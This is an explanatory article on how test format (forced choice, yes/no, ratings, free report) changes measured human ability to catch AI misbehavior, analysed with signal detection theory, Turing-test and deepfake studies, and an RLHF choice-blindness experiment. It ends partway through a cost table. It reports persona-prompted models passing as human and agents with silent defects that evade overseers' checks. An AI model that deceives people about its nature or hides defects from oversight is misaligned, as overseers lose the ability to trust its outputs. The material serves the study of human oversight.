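# How Response Format Changes Measured Human Ability to Catch AI Misbehavior

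## The four response formats and how detection is scored

People oversee AI systems largely by reading what the systems produce and rejecting misbehavior. Misbehavior here means an AI output or action that the overseer ought to reject, such as a false answer, a deception, a planted bug or a dangerous command. To measure how well people do this, researchers show reviewers a mix of good and bad outputs and count how many bad ones they catch. The count depends on the form of the question as well as the reviewers' skill, so the same reviewer can appear capable on one kind of test and nearly useless on another. Items that contain misbehavior are called targets, and items without it are called clean.

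A tester can use any of four response formats to measure whether a nurse catches a health chatbot's wrong replies. For example, a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin might ask whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, and the chatbot might say it is, even though taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

In a forced choice, the nurse sees the bad reply next to one or more clean ones, is told that exactly one is bad, and has to pick it. With two items, this is called two-alternative forced choice, or 2AFC. In a yes/no test, the nurse sees a single reply and says whether it is bad. With a rating scale, the nurse also sees a single reply but grades it, say from 1 (surely fine) to 5 (surely bad). In free report, the nurse reads the material and describes anything wrong with it, with no list to choose from. Psychologists have long used forced-choice, yes/no and rating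 tasks, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard definitions. It defines forced choice generally, as picking one target among *m* items, so someone who guesses is right 1/*m* of the time.

### What the question gives away

Each format hands the judge a different amount of information before the judging starts.

| Format | Is there a target? | How many? | Where? | What counts as a problem? |
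|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Yes, for certain | One per set | In one of the items on show | The question names it, and the clean items offer a contrast |
| Yes/no | Unknown | One or none | In this item, if anywhere | The question names it |
| Rating scale | Unknown | One or none | In this item, if anywhere | The label on the scale names it |
| Free report | Unknown | Unknown | Anywhere in the material | The judge decides |

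A nurse in the forced-choice test knows from the start that something is wrong. If one reply allows ibuprofen and the other warns against it, the contradiction also shows where the problem is, and the nurse only has to decide which reply is right. A nurse in the yes/no test must notice the problem without these clues, but has only one short reply to check. A free-report reviewer with a long document must also find the place and decide whether an odd phrase, a missing caveat or a dubious dose is worth reporting. Instructions can change any of these conditions. A tester may tell yes/no judges that a tenth of the replies are bad (the base rate, or share of all items that are targets), or give free-report reviewers a checklist of error types.

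Medical imaging researchers distinguish between tasks where the observer knows where to look and tasks where the observer doesn't, and they score the two differently. In *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, the location-known task puts a possible lesion at one known pixel, while the location-unknown task allows it at any of many positions. In the location-unknown task, the observer has to search, and a detection counts only if the observer also locates the lesion correctly. Similarly, a free-report reviewer who says only that a document is "wrong somewhere" has found very little.

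A judge's prior beliefs can greatly affect detection accuracy. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review of 30 studies on telling AI-made content from human work, includes a small experiment in which 21 women held text conversations with a person or an AI. Accuracy was 85% when they knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI and 52% when they did not.

A forced choice can also give judges false information in advance, and their answers will not reveal it. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) showed 251 judges pairs of opinion pieces and asked which one a human had written. The judges did not know that both writers in every pair had had access to the same chatbot. Across 1,999 choices, they picked the piece by the writer whom Tabach had warned about AI-detection software 54% of the time. A yes/no question about each piece would have let judges answer that a human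 had written both or neither.

### Two bell curves and a criterion

Comparing scores across formats requires a model of how judges reach their answers, usually signal detection theory. The theory treats a judge's ability to tell targets from clean items separately from the judge's readiness to raise an alarm. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the early 1950s, but Wixted's (2026) encyclopedia article, *Signal Detection Theory*, traces it back to Gustav Fechner. In 1860, Fechner proposed that the same weight does not feel equally heavy every time a person lifts it, because the nervous system adds random noise. A person who repeatedly compares 20 grams with 18 grams will therefore sometimes name the lighter weight as the heavier one because it felt heavier on that trial, rather than because they were guessing.

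*Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by Landy, gives the example of someone peering down a foggy street. The sound of footsteps, a trace of perfume and a faint outline combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. In the same way, a half-remembered drug warning, the lack of any caveat and the reply's confident tone combine into the nurse's level of suspicion. Bad replies arouse more suspicion on average, but some of them read well and some good replies read oddly, so suspicion varies within both groups.

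In the simplest version of the theory, a judge's levels of suspicion for clean items form a bell curve (a normal distribution). Those for targets form a second bell curve of the same width, centered at a higher level of suspicion. Suspicion is measured in units of the curves' common standard deviation, with zero at the middle of the clean curve. The middle of the target curve is then at d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the judge's sensitivity. The curves coincide when d′ is 0, so the judge can only guess, and they overlap little when d′ is 3.

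A yes/no judge also needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags an item only when suspicion exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of targets the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean items flagged. Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate this with curves two standard deviations apart and a criterion of 0.5. About 93% of the target curve and 31% of the clean curve lie above that point. Raising the criterion lowers both rates. The judge can catch more targets while flagging fewer clean items only if the curves overlap less.

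In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply the scheme to people who check AI drafts at work. A hit is an error that the person corrects, and a false alarm is a true statement that the person changes. They point out that scoring only hits rewards suspicion. Wixted describes the same fault in research, where accuracy scores are still published from tests with only one kind of item. If every reply in the nurse's test is bad, a nurse who flags everything scores 100%, even without reading the replies.

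Adding clean items and reporting the percentage correct reduces this problem, but the score still depends on the person's criterion. Wixted compares two people on a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. The first recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognize 16% of the new ones, so they score 84% correct overall. The second has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, so they score 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2, and the second person scores ten points lower because they say "old" more readily.

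The calculation behind that verdict is short. Let z(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Call the criterion *k*. The false-alarm rate is the part of the clean curve above *k*, which makes *k* equal to −z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the part of the target curve above *k*. Since that curve is centered on d′, the distance d′ − *k* equals z(hit rate). Adding the two distances gives

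d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The position of the criterion needs a reference point. The neutral one is the midpoint between the curves, d′/2, where they cross and where a judge favors neither answer. The distance of *k* from that midpoint is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A judge who demands a lot of evidence before flagging has a positive c, and one who flags easily has a negative c. Wixted's first person has a c of 0, and the second has a c of about −1.

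In Landy's worked example, an observer catches 47 of 60 targets and flags 21 of 60 clean trials. The hit rate is 0.783 and the false-alarm rate is 0.35, so d′ = 0.784 + 0.385 = 1.17. The midpoint formula gives c = −0.20, a mild lean toward "yes". Landy gives c = +0.385 for the same data because the chapter measures the criterion from the middle of the clean curve. Bias figures from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same zero point.

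If a reviewer in a small test catches all ten planted errors, the hit rate is 1, z(1) is infinite and d′ has no usable value. A common correction adds 0.5 to both the hit and false-alarm counts, and 1 to both the number of targets and the number of clean items, before computing the rates. Peh and colleagues recommend this correction for checks on AI drafts, which usually contain few errors, and suggest estimating d′ over several drafts.

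### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a judge's hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. Each point on the curve is the pair of rates at one criterion. The curve starts at the lower left, where the judge flags nothing, and ends at the upper right, where the judge flags everything. When d′ = 0, the curve is the straight diagonal between those corners. The greater the judge's sensitivity, the further the curve bows toward the upper left, where the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

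A researcher can trace the curve by running the same yes/no test several times, asking participants to be more or less cautious each time. With a rating scale, one run is enough. If the scale has five levels of suspicion, the researcher first counts only a rating of 5 as a flag and works out the two rates, then does the same counting 4 and 5, then 3 to 5, then 2 to 5. Each cutoff acts as a different criterion, so five levels give four points on the curve.

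The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes detection ability in one number that does not depend on where the judge draws the line. It is 0.5 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect judge. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, reports an AUC of 0.82 for people who tried to recognize AI-written messages among short German chat messages. This means that, given one AI-written message and one human message chosen at random, there is an 82% chance that the judges find the AI-written one more AI-like.

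Ratings also test an assumption that yes/no data leave unchecked, which is that the two bell curves behind the d′ formula have equal width. If one curve is wider, d′ changes whenever the criterion moves, even though the judge's ability to tell bad outputs from clean ones has not changed. Under this model, plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) gives a straight line whose slope is the clean curve's width divided by the target curve's, so equal widths give a slope of 1. In Landy's illustration, the target curve is three times as wide and the slope is one third. AI outputs may show a similar pattern, because some bad outputs are glaring while others are nearly invisible. Rival threshold theories assume no continuous evidence. In these theories, a judge either detects the problem or does not, and sometimes answers against that inner state, which produces an ROC of two straight lines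 with a corner. Wixted objects that people readily give graded confidence, which an all-or-nothing signal does not easily explain.

### Two links between the formats

Signal detection theory predicts how a judge with a known d′ will do in a forced choice. Suppose the nurse reads two replies, one bad and one clean, and picks the more suspicious one as bad. The suspicion each reply arouses is an independent random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on d′ for the bad reply and on 0 for the clean one. The nurse is right whenever the draw for the bad reply is larger.

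The difference of two independent normal draws is itself normal. Its mean is d′ − 0 = d′. Variances add, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is √2. The chance that such a variable exceeds zero is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of d′/√2. With Φ for that share,

2AFC accuracy = Φ(d′/√2).

A neutral yes/no judge, with the criterion at the midpoint, is right on a share Φ(d′/2) of items. The share in 2AFC is Φ(d′/√2), which is larger. The same person scores higher there without being any more perceptive, because the second item supplies extra evidence. Landy expresses this as a ratio of sensitivities. If the target state is "the bad reply is on the right," the relevant quantity is the suspicion on the right minus the suspicion on the left. It averages +d′ when the bad reply is on the right and −d′ when it is on the left, with a standard deviation of √2 in both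 cases. The two means are therefore 2d′/√2 standard deviations apart, or √2 times d′. This gives the usual prediction that sensitivity in 2AFC should be √2 times sensitivity in yes/no. Experimenters can test that prediction, and real observers do not always meet it. The derivation assumes independent draws and a judge with no preference for either position, but Landy notes that people often favor one.

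The other link is between forced choice and the ROC curve, and it holds for curves of any shape. In a 2AFC trial, a randomly drawn target has some level of suspicion *t*, and the judge picks correctly if the clean item's level is below *t*. The probability of that is 1 minus the false-alarm rate the same judge would have with a criterion at *t*. The 2AFC accuracy is the average of this probability over all targets.

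The area under the ROC curve is the sum of thin horizontal strips, one for each small step of the criterion. When the criterion drops from just above *t* to just below it, the hit rate rises by the share of targets whose suspicion lies in that narrow band. That rise is the strip's height. The strip runs from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot, so its length is 1 minus the false-alarm rate at *t*. Adding up height times length therefore gives the average of 1 minus the false-alarm rate at *t*, weighted by the share of targets at *t*. This is the same average as before, so the area under the yes/no ROC curve equals the proportion correct in 2AFC. With two bell curves of equal width, both equal Φ(d′/√2).

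Researchers can use the two links to put results from different formats on one scale. A proportion correct *P* corresponds to d′ = 2z(*P*) in a neutral yes/no test with equal numbers of clean items and targets, and to d′ = √2 z(*P*) in 2AFC.

### One judge in every format

If the nurse has a d′ of 1, the curves overlap heavily, as they might for someone with general training but no special knowledge of drug interactions.

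In a yes/no test with a neutral criterion of 0.5, halfway between the curves, the nurse flags 69% of the bad replies and 31% of the clean ones. If half the replies are bad, 69% of the answers are correct. In 2AFC, the nurse picks the bad reply 76% of the time, since Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. When the nurse must pick the one bad reply out of four, accuracy falls to 55%, but chance accuracy also falls, from 50% to 25%.

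Suppose next that the clinic wants few false alarms and allows the nurse to flag only 5% of clean replies. The criterion must rise to 1.645, the point above which 5% of the clean curve lies. The target curve is centered on 1, so the criterion is now 0.645 standard deviations above its center, and the nurse catches only 26% of the bad replies. With equal numbers of clean and bad replies, the percentage correct falls only from 69% to about 60%, even though the nurse misses about three bad replies in four.

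On a five-level rating scale, the nurse might place the cuts between levels at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.645. The four ROC points then have false-alarm rates of 50%, 31%, 16% and 5%, with hit rates of 84%, 69%, 50% and 26%. The area under the smooth curve through them is 0.76, equal to the 2AFC score. Joining the points with straight lines instead gives 0.74, the kind of underestimate that Stanislaw and Todorov warn about.

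In a free-report version of the task, the false claim about ibuprofen appears in a patient leaflet with 19 true statements. If the nurse judges each statement separately, with d′ = 1 and the same strict criterion of 1.645, the nurse flags the false statement 26% of the time. Each true statement has a 5% chance of being flagged, so the nurse also flags about one true statement per leaflet on average (19 × 0.05 = 0.95). The chance of at least one false alarm is 62%. A neutral criterion would raise the detection rate to 69%, but the nurse would also flag nearly six true statements per leaflet, which few authors would accept. If the tester reveals that exactly one statement is false and asks the nurse to point to it, the task becomes a forced choice among 20. The nurse then succeeds 23% of the time, compared with 5% for someone guessing.

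| Task for a judge with d′ = 1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Yes/no, neutral criterion | 69% of targets caught, 31% of clean items flagged |
| Yes/no, at most 5% of clean items flagged | 26% of targets caught |
| Rating scale | AUC of 0.76 |
| 2AFC | 76% correct |
| Forced choice among four | 55% correct |
| Free report, 20 statements with one false, strict criterion | False statement found 26% of the time, about one true statement flagged |

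A report headed "reviewers identify 76% of dangerous answers" and a report headed "reviewers miss 74% of dangerous answers" could both describe this nurse.

The free-report figures are generous because they assume that reviewers pay equal attention to all 20 statements and that the text divides neatly into statements. Neither is true of real reports. A reviewer may object to half a sentence, to the order of the advice or to something that is missing. Nobody can then count the clean items the reviewer could have flagged, so there is no false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′.

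Radiologists have faced the same problem with scans, where a reader may mark any number of suspicious spots. *Influence of study design on digital pathology image quality evaluation* describes the raw data as an arbitrary number of marks per image, each with a rating. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of incidental findings on abdominal scans, uses the usual solution, which is to plot the share of real abnormalities that the reader located, which cannot exceed 1, against the average number of false marks per case, which has no upper limit. Our nurse would be at 0.95 false marks per leaflet and 26% of errors found. To get an area under the curve between 0 and 1, the radiologists also computed a variant that uses the rating of the highest-rated false mark on each case as the false-alarm rating for the whole case. An overseer's free reports on AI outputs can be scored the same way if someone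 has decided in advance what the real errors are and which comments count as finding them.

### What the experiments ask people to detect

Much of the evidence on human judges comes from proxies for AI misbehavior, chiefly deepfakes (AI-made images, voices or videos that pass for real ones) and machine-written text. These proxies are convenient because the experimenter knows where each item came from and can make thousands of them.

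People do poorly on these tasks. Ramos found that 17 of the 30 studies in the review reported no convincing sign of better-than-chance detection and that six did report convincing signs, with the highest score, 100%, coming from two expert poets. The review collected only proportions correct, which mix sensitivity with criterion, and the studies differed too much for Ramos to pool them. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers on deepfakes with 86,155 participants, pooled both d′ and accuracy and found performance at chance level. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants and found 56.1% correct, slightly but reliably above chance. Their participants were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones, as expected if they lean toward calling a face real.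 The d′ implied by 56.1% correct also depends on the format: it is 0.31 for a yes/no test with a neutral criterion but only 0.22 for 2AFC.

Rating data can show even weaker detection. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants gave 2,318 scored judgments of whether a news text came from a machine. The average scores for human and machine texts differed by 0.04 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the AUC would be 0.51.

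Proxy studies in which people try to spot machine-written text are a weak guide to how well people will detect real misbehavior, such as how often the nurse will catch the bad advice on ibuprofen. A machine-written leaflet can be entirely correct, and its origin is often impossible to check from the text alone, whereas a false claim about a drug can be looked up. Proxy studies are more useful for comparing response formats, because the arithmetic of criteria and comparisons is the same whatever people are trying to detect.

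The two bell curves leave out the search for evidence, which matters in studies with real defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents whose work contained silent defects, faults that cause no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at detection varied a great deal. Someone judging a deepfake sees all the evidence at once, but someone overseeing an agent has to look for it, so d′ for a given defect depends on which checks the overseer thinks to run. If they are the wrong checks, d′ stays near zero however long the overseer spends on them.

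## The case for forced choice

A stricter criterion cut the nurse's hit rate from 69% to 26% without changing the nurse's sensitivity. A forced choice keeps the criterion from affecting the score, because the nurse must pick the worse of two replies and cannot answer "neither" out of caution or "both" out of suspicion. The score therefore reflects how well the nurse can tell bad replies from clean ones.

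Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, argue for forced choice in research on recognition memory, where the usual test shows one item at a time and asks whether the person has seen it before. Their main recommendation is to "use 2-AFC [two-alternative forced choice] whenever possible". Their examples come from memory, but they say the same problem affects any attempt to separate sensitivity from response bias. That would include tests of whether reviewers can find planted bugs.

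### Six measures that pick the wrong winner

In their main example, Tim and John each study 1,000 objects and then see them again, mixed with 1,000 new ones. Tim recognizes 900 of the old objects but also claims to recognize 500 of the new ones. John recognizes 800 old objects and claims to recognize 150 new ones. To say who has the better memory, a researcher needs to know how many old objects Tim would have recognized if he had John's false-alarm rate. One pair of rates per person isn't enough to work this out, so every formula in common use relies on an assumption to estimate it.

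| Measure | What it assumes | Tim | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | Memory is all-or-none | 70% | 82.5% |
| Corrected hit rate (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) | Memory is all-or-none, and false alarms are guesses | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| K (corrected hit rate times number of items) | As above, so that one can count the items remembered | 400 | 650 |
| Diagnosticity ratio (hit rate divided by false-alarm rate) | Hits and false alarms stay in proportion as the criterion moves | 1.8 | 5.3 |
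| d′ | Two bell curves of equal width | 1.28 | 1.88 |
| A′ (an estimate of ROC area from one pair of rates) | A fixed ROC shape that few real data sets match | 0.81 | 0.89 |

John does better on all six measures, yet Brady and colleagues constructed the example so that Tim has the better memory. They sort Tim's memories into six levels of strength. If Tim said "old" only at the top level, he would have 200 hits and 25 false alarms. Each more lenient criterion adds to both counts: 700 and 50, then 850 and 100, then 900 and 500, then 950 and 750. Tim happened to use the fourth of these criteria. With the third, he would have had more hits and fewer false alarms than John, and his d′ would have been 2.32 instead of 1.28. d′ is meant to be unaffected by the criterion, but it changes here because Tim's ROC curve lacks the symmetrical shape that two equal bell curves produce. Brady and colleagues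 show that ROC curves from real memory experiments are usually asymmetrical too.

In a forced choice between a random old object and a random new one, Tim is right 87.8% of the time and John 78.9%. Tim's figure equals the area under the straight lines joining the five criteria above, because forced-choice accuracy equals ROC area for curves of any shape. Converting the two percentages into d′ gives 1.65 and 1.14, and converting them into corrected hit rates gives 76% and 58%. The size of the gap depends on the formula, but Tim scores higher under each one because they all rise with the percentage correct.

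The six measures can also contradict one another. The nurse with a d′ of 1 has a diagnosticity ratio of 5.2 and a corrected hit rate of 0.21 at the strict criterion, compared with 2.2 and 0.38 at the neutral criterion. The strict nurse is better by the ratio, the neutral nurse is better by the corrected hit rate, and they are equal by d′. Since different branches of memory research use different measures, Brady and colleagues argue that findings from different branches cannot be combined, and that some reported differences in memory are really differences in willingness to say "yes".

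Some memory researchers object that forced choice inflates scores, because a person may pick the right boat only because the other boat is obviously new. But yes/no scores that account for false alarms have the same property, since a person can get a high d′ by confidently rejecting new items. Both formats measure a difference between two kinds of item. Forced choice makes that difference visible, so the tester has to think about which clean item to put beside each target. A planted bug is easier to catch next to immaculate code than next to clumsy but correct code.

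A more practical difficulty is that judges do not always compare the options. Brady and colleagues cite one experiment in which people favored the word on the left, sometimes judging that word alone, as if answering a yes/no question, and an eye-tracking study in which people sometimes answered without looking at every option. Such habits lower accuracy, so a forced-choice score can understate ability. Other experiments have found negligible side bias. To limit and detect it, testers can put the target on each side equally often, tell the judges so, and check afterward that about half the answers went each way.

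### The Turing test in two formats

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measures whether an interrogator can tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Turing's version is a forced choice, because the interrogator questions one of each and decides which is the person. Many later experimenters used a two-party version, in which the interrogator questions a single witness and says "human" or "AI". Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run both versions. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they chose the two-party version because it is easier to run and because the result does not depend on how humanlike a third player happens to be.

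The study had 500 online participants in five groups. One group played the human witnesses. Each member of the other four groups spent five minutes questioning either a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4 had instructions to write like a young person who uses slang, misspells words and doesn't take the game very seriously. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and the real people in 67%.

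Jones and Bergen concluded that interrogators were no better than chance at identifying GPT-4, because 54% did not differ reliably from 50%. But 50% is the right benchmark only for judges with no preference for either answer. Judges who cannot tell the two apart and like to answer "human" would give that answer equally often to machines and to people, at whatever rate suits them. The test of discrimination is therefore whether the rates for GPT-4 and for real people differ, and they did (p = 0.017). Counting "human" as the flag, the hit rate is 0.67 and the false-alarm rate is 0.54, so

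d′ = z(0.67) − z(0.54) = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34.

The criterion *c* is −0.27, which means interrogators leaned toward answering "human". The d′ of 0.34 is low but not zero, and it is imprecise because each group had roughly 100 interrogators. By the √2 relation, interrogators in a forced-choice test, who see GPT-4 and a person side by side, should pick the person about 60% of the time (Φ(0.34/√2) ≈ 0.60).

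Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, switched to Turing's original three-party format for three reasons. Interrogators can compare the machine with an actual person instead of with their idea of one. They also know that exactly one witness is a machine, so they cannot err by calling everyone human. Finally, a pass supports a stronger conclusion, because a machine that wins half its three-party games is, in their view, indistinguishable from a person, while one that does well in a two-party test is only easy to mistake for one.

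The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. They took turns as interrogator and witness, and each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. Some models received only a minimal prompt, while others received a persona prompt telling them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the results of 1,023 games, with each percentage converted to d′ on the single-item scale.

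| AI witness | Chosen as the human | Interrogator correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 27% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 38% | 62% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | 64% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | 79% | 1.14 |

In the top row, interrogators were right only 27% of the time. If they had seen no difference between GPT-4.5 and people, they would have been right half the time, so they were picking up a real difference and misinterpreting it. Reversing every answer would have made them right 73% of the time. A result near 50% can also come from judges who err in opposite directions. LLaMa with the persona won 45% of its games against undergraduates and 65% against online workers, or 56% overall. A 50% win rate is therefore weaker evidence of indistinguishability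 than Jones and Bergen suggest.

Forced choice alone did not push scores below chance. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 50 people each read 50 transcripts of two-party games and judge every witness separately. Readers called GPT-4o with a persona prompt human 84% of the time and real people human 73% of the time, a below-chance d′ of −0.38. GPT-4o passed as human in 77% of two-party games with a persona prompt but won only 21% of three-party games with a minimal prompt. Prompts strongly affect these results, so the drop cannot be attributed to the format.

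ELIZA allows a fairer comparison because it has no persona prompt to vary. The two-party figures (67% for people, 22% for ELIZA) give a d′ of 1.21, which predicts 80% correct in a forced choice. The three-party interrogators were correct 77% of the time. This is a loose check, because the two tests used different interrogators and human witnesses and the online workers alone scored 73%, but it gives no sign that having a real person to compare with ELIZA helped more than the d′ calculation predicts.

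*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported the five-minute games. The 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* adds a replication with 205 new participants and 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes. The median conversation length rose from eight messages to 22. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. With more time, they got better at spotting ELIZA but still picked the persona-prompted models more often than the people.

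Jones and Bergen avoided a third player in 2024 because they worried that a machine's win rate would depend partly on the person it competes against. That worry still applies, since an evasive or bored human witness makes the machine seem more human by comparison. Students did slightly better than online workers, and UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, suggests this may be because they could question each other about their shared campus experience.

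### Deployment rarely supplies a clean twin

Jones and Bergen consider it an advantage that the judge knows one witness is a machine, but other researchers consider it a defect. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, lists two-alternative forced choice among testing conditions "not present in the real world", along with instant feedback, unlimited time and telling participants what share of the items is fake. A person scrolling through a news feed sees one video at a time, with no authentic version beside it and no notice that a fake is present.

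The researchers therefore showed 1,276 participants images, clips and recordings one at a time, in a format resembling a news feed. Participants were right 51.2% of the time. They labeled 38.8% of the synthetic items and 35.4% of the authentic ones as synthetic, which gives a d′ of about 0.09 and a clear bias toward answering "authentic". At that d′, the same people would have scored about 53% in a forced choice.

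The 53% and the d′ of 0.09 both indicate that people can barely perceive the difference, and a forced choice would have shown this without the lean toward "authentic". But someone who wants to know how many fakes get past the public needs the 38.8%, which a forced-choice score can't provide because it contains no information about where people put their criterion. Brady and colleagues accept a version of this point. They note that a witness at a police lineup may reject everyone in it, and they recommend ROC analysis for such tasks.

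The study is weaker evidence that realistic conditions make people worse at detection. The paper suggests this because earlier experiments with video and audio found higher accuracy, but it acknowledges that the studies differ too much for a detailed comparison. The study's feed also lacked captions, comments and a way to check sources, all of which a real user would have.

AI developers can sometimes create a twin by running the same model twice on the same request. They can then show a reviewer both outputs, but they cannot guarantee that exactly one is bad. If both contain the same error, a reviewer who has to choose will pick one anyway, as Tabach's judges did when both writers had access to a chatbot.

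### Asking for the fake and asking for the original

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found that when people choose between an AI's answer and a human's, it matters a good deal which one they are asked to identify. If judges simply compared two items and picked the more suspicious one, asking for the bad item or the good one should give the same result, because identifying one identifies the other. Each of 3,824 people read a short story involving irony, deception or misunderstanding and two answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model. The experimenters kept only correct answers so that nobody could spot a source by its mistakes. Half the participants had to say which answer was the AI's and half which was the human's. The experimenters balanced the order of the answers and used every pair with both questions.

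| Model that wrote the AI answers | d′ when asked for the AI's answer | d′ when asked for the human's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ without the √2 correction, so their figures are larger than single-item values. On the scale used for the Turing tests above, the GPT-5 figures are about 0.54 and 0.19. These correspond to roughly 65% and 55% correct on the same pairs of texts.

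The texts contained plenty of evidence about which answers were GPT-5's, but people used it poorly. A statistical model using features such as punctuation, typing errors and length separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, and GPT-5 itself, acting as judge, had a d′ of 2.09 with one question and 2.01 with the other. People still treated long answers as a sign of AI, which had worked against GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers were about as long as the human ones. They also used the informative features less well when they were looking for the human. Frequent chatbot users did better than others when asked to pick the AI's answer but not when asked to pick the human's. Perhaps people know some signs that a text is machine-made but check for them only when the question makes them think of machines.

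This result shows that forced-choice scores still depend on which evidence the question prompts people to use, even though the format removes the criterion for saying "yes". Jones and Bergen asked interrogators to find the human. That question gave lower scores in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so the interrogators might have done better if asked to find the machine. Nobody has rerun the three-party test that way. In tests of oversight, the tester can address this fairly easily by naming the misbehavior in the question ("which of these contains a security flaw?") instead of asking which output is better.

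### Choices that people do not remember making

Developers routinely train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of two responses and developers train the model on those picks. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold such choices, using a method that psychologists developed with photographs of faces. An experimenter secretly swaps the photograph a person chose for the one they rejected, then asks them to explain their choice. Most people explain a choice they never made, a phenomenon called choice blindness.

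Wu asked 50 online participants to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each. After some choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Participants could no longer see the two responses side by side. On four trials per person, the page showed the response that the participant had rejected. Participants failed to object on 91% of these 200 trials (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet.

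Some of these people probably noticed more than they reported. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said in the justification that the response was the wrong one, so criticizing the response was not enough. By Wu's broader measure, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward.

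The experiment is a weaker objection to forced choice than the 91% suggests. The swaps came after the choice, so they tested whether people remembered their decision and were willing to contradict the screen. A person can correctly pick the response with a planted error and forget a moment later which one it was. The pairs also had no known correct answer. Many were close calls, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Wu did not test a yes/no or rating format, so the same thing might happen when people have to defend a verdict on a single response. The result does count against the common safeguard of asking judges to explain their choices and treating a fluent explanation as proof that they had a reason.

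## The case for yes/no judgments

Forced-choice tests don't measure the criterion, which is how suspicious a reviewer must be before rejecting something. In oversight, the criterion determines what gets through. A nurse sees one AI reply about ibuprofen and either sends it or holds it back. A radiologist signs an AI-written report or corrects it, and a programmer approves a coding agent's command or refuses it. None of them has a clean version for comparison or a guarantee that something is wrong. A yes/no test requires the same kind of decision, so it measures the caution people bring to the job along with their ability.

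Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, base their account of oversight on yes/no judgments. They argue that oversight of high-risk AI works only if people reliably detect errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They describe an overseer by sensitivity and response bias, which corresponds to the criterion. The task, the system and the person can each affect both. If the errors are unfair decisions, the tester must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which decisions are targets.

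How much response bias matters depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 chatbot replies are bad, and sending a bad reply costs the clinic 20 times as much as holding back a good one. The nurse should hold a reply whenever sending it has the higher expected cost. If f₁ and f₀ are the heights of the target and clean curves at the nurse's level of suspicion, that is whenever

0.1 × f₁ × 20 > 0.9 × f₀ × 1,

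or f₁/f₀ > 0.45. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of heights at suspicion *x* is exp(d′*x* − d′²/2). With a d′ of 1, the ratio reaches 0.45 at *x* = 0.5 + ln(0.45) = −0.30, far below the neutral criterion of 0.5.

| Nurse's criterion | Bad replies sent (of 100) | Good replies held (of 900) | Total cost, in good replies held |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 (cheapest) | 10 | 556 | 750 |
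| 0.5 (neutral) | 31 | 278 | 895 |
| 1.645 (strict) | 74 | 45 | 1,526 |

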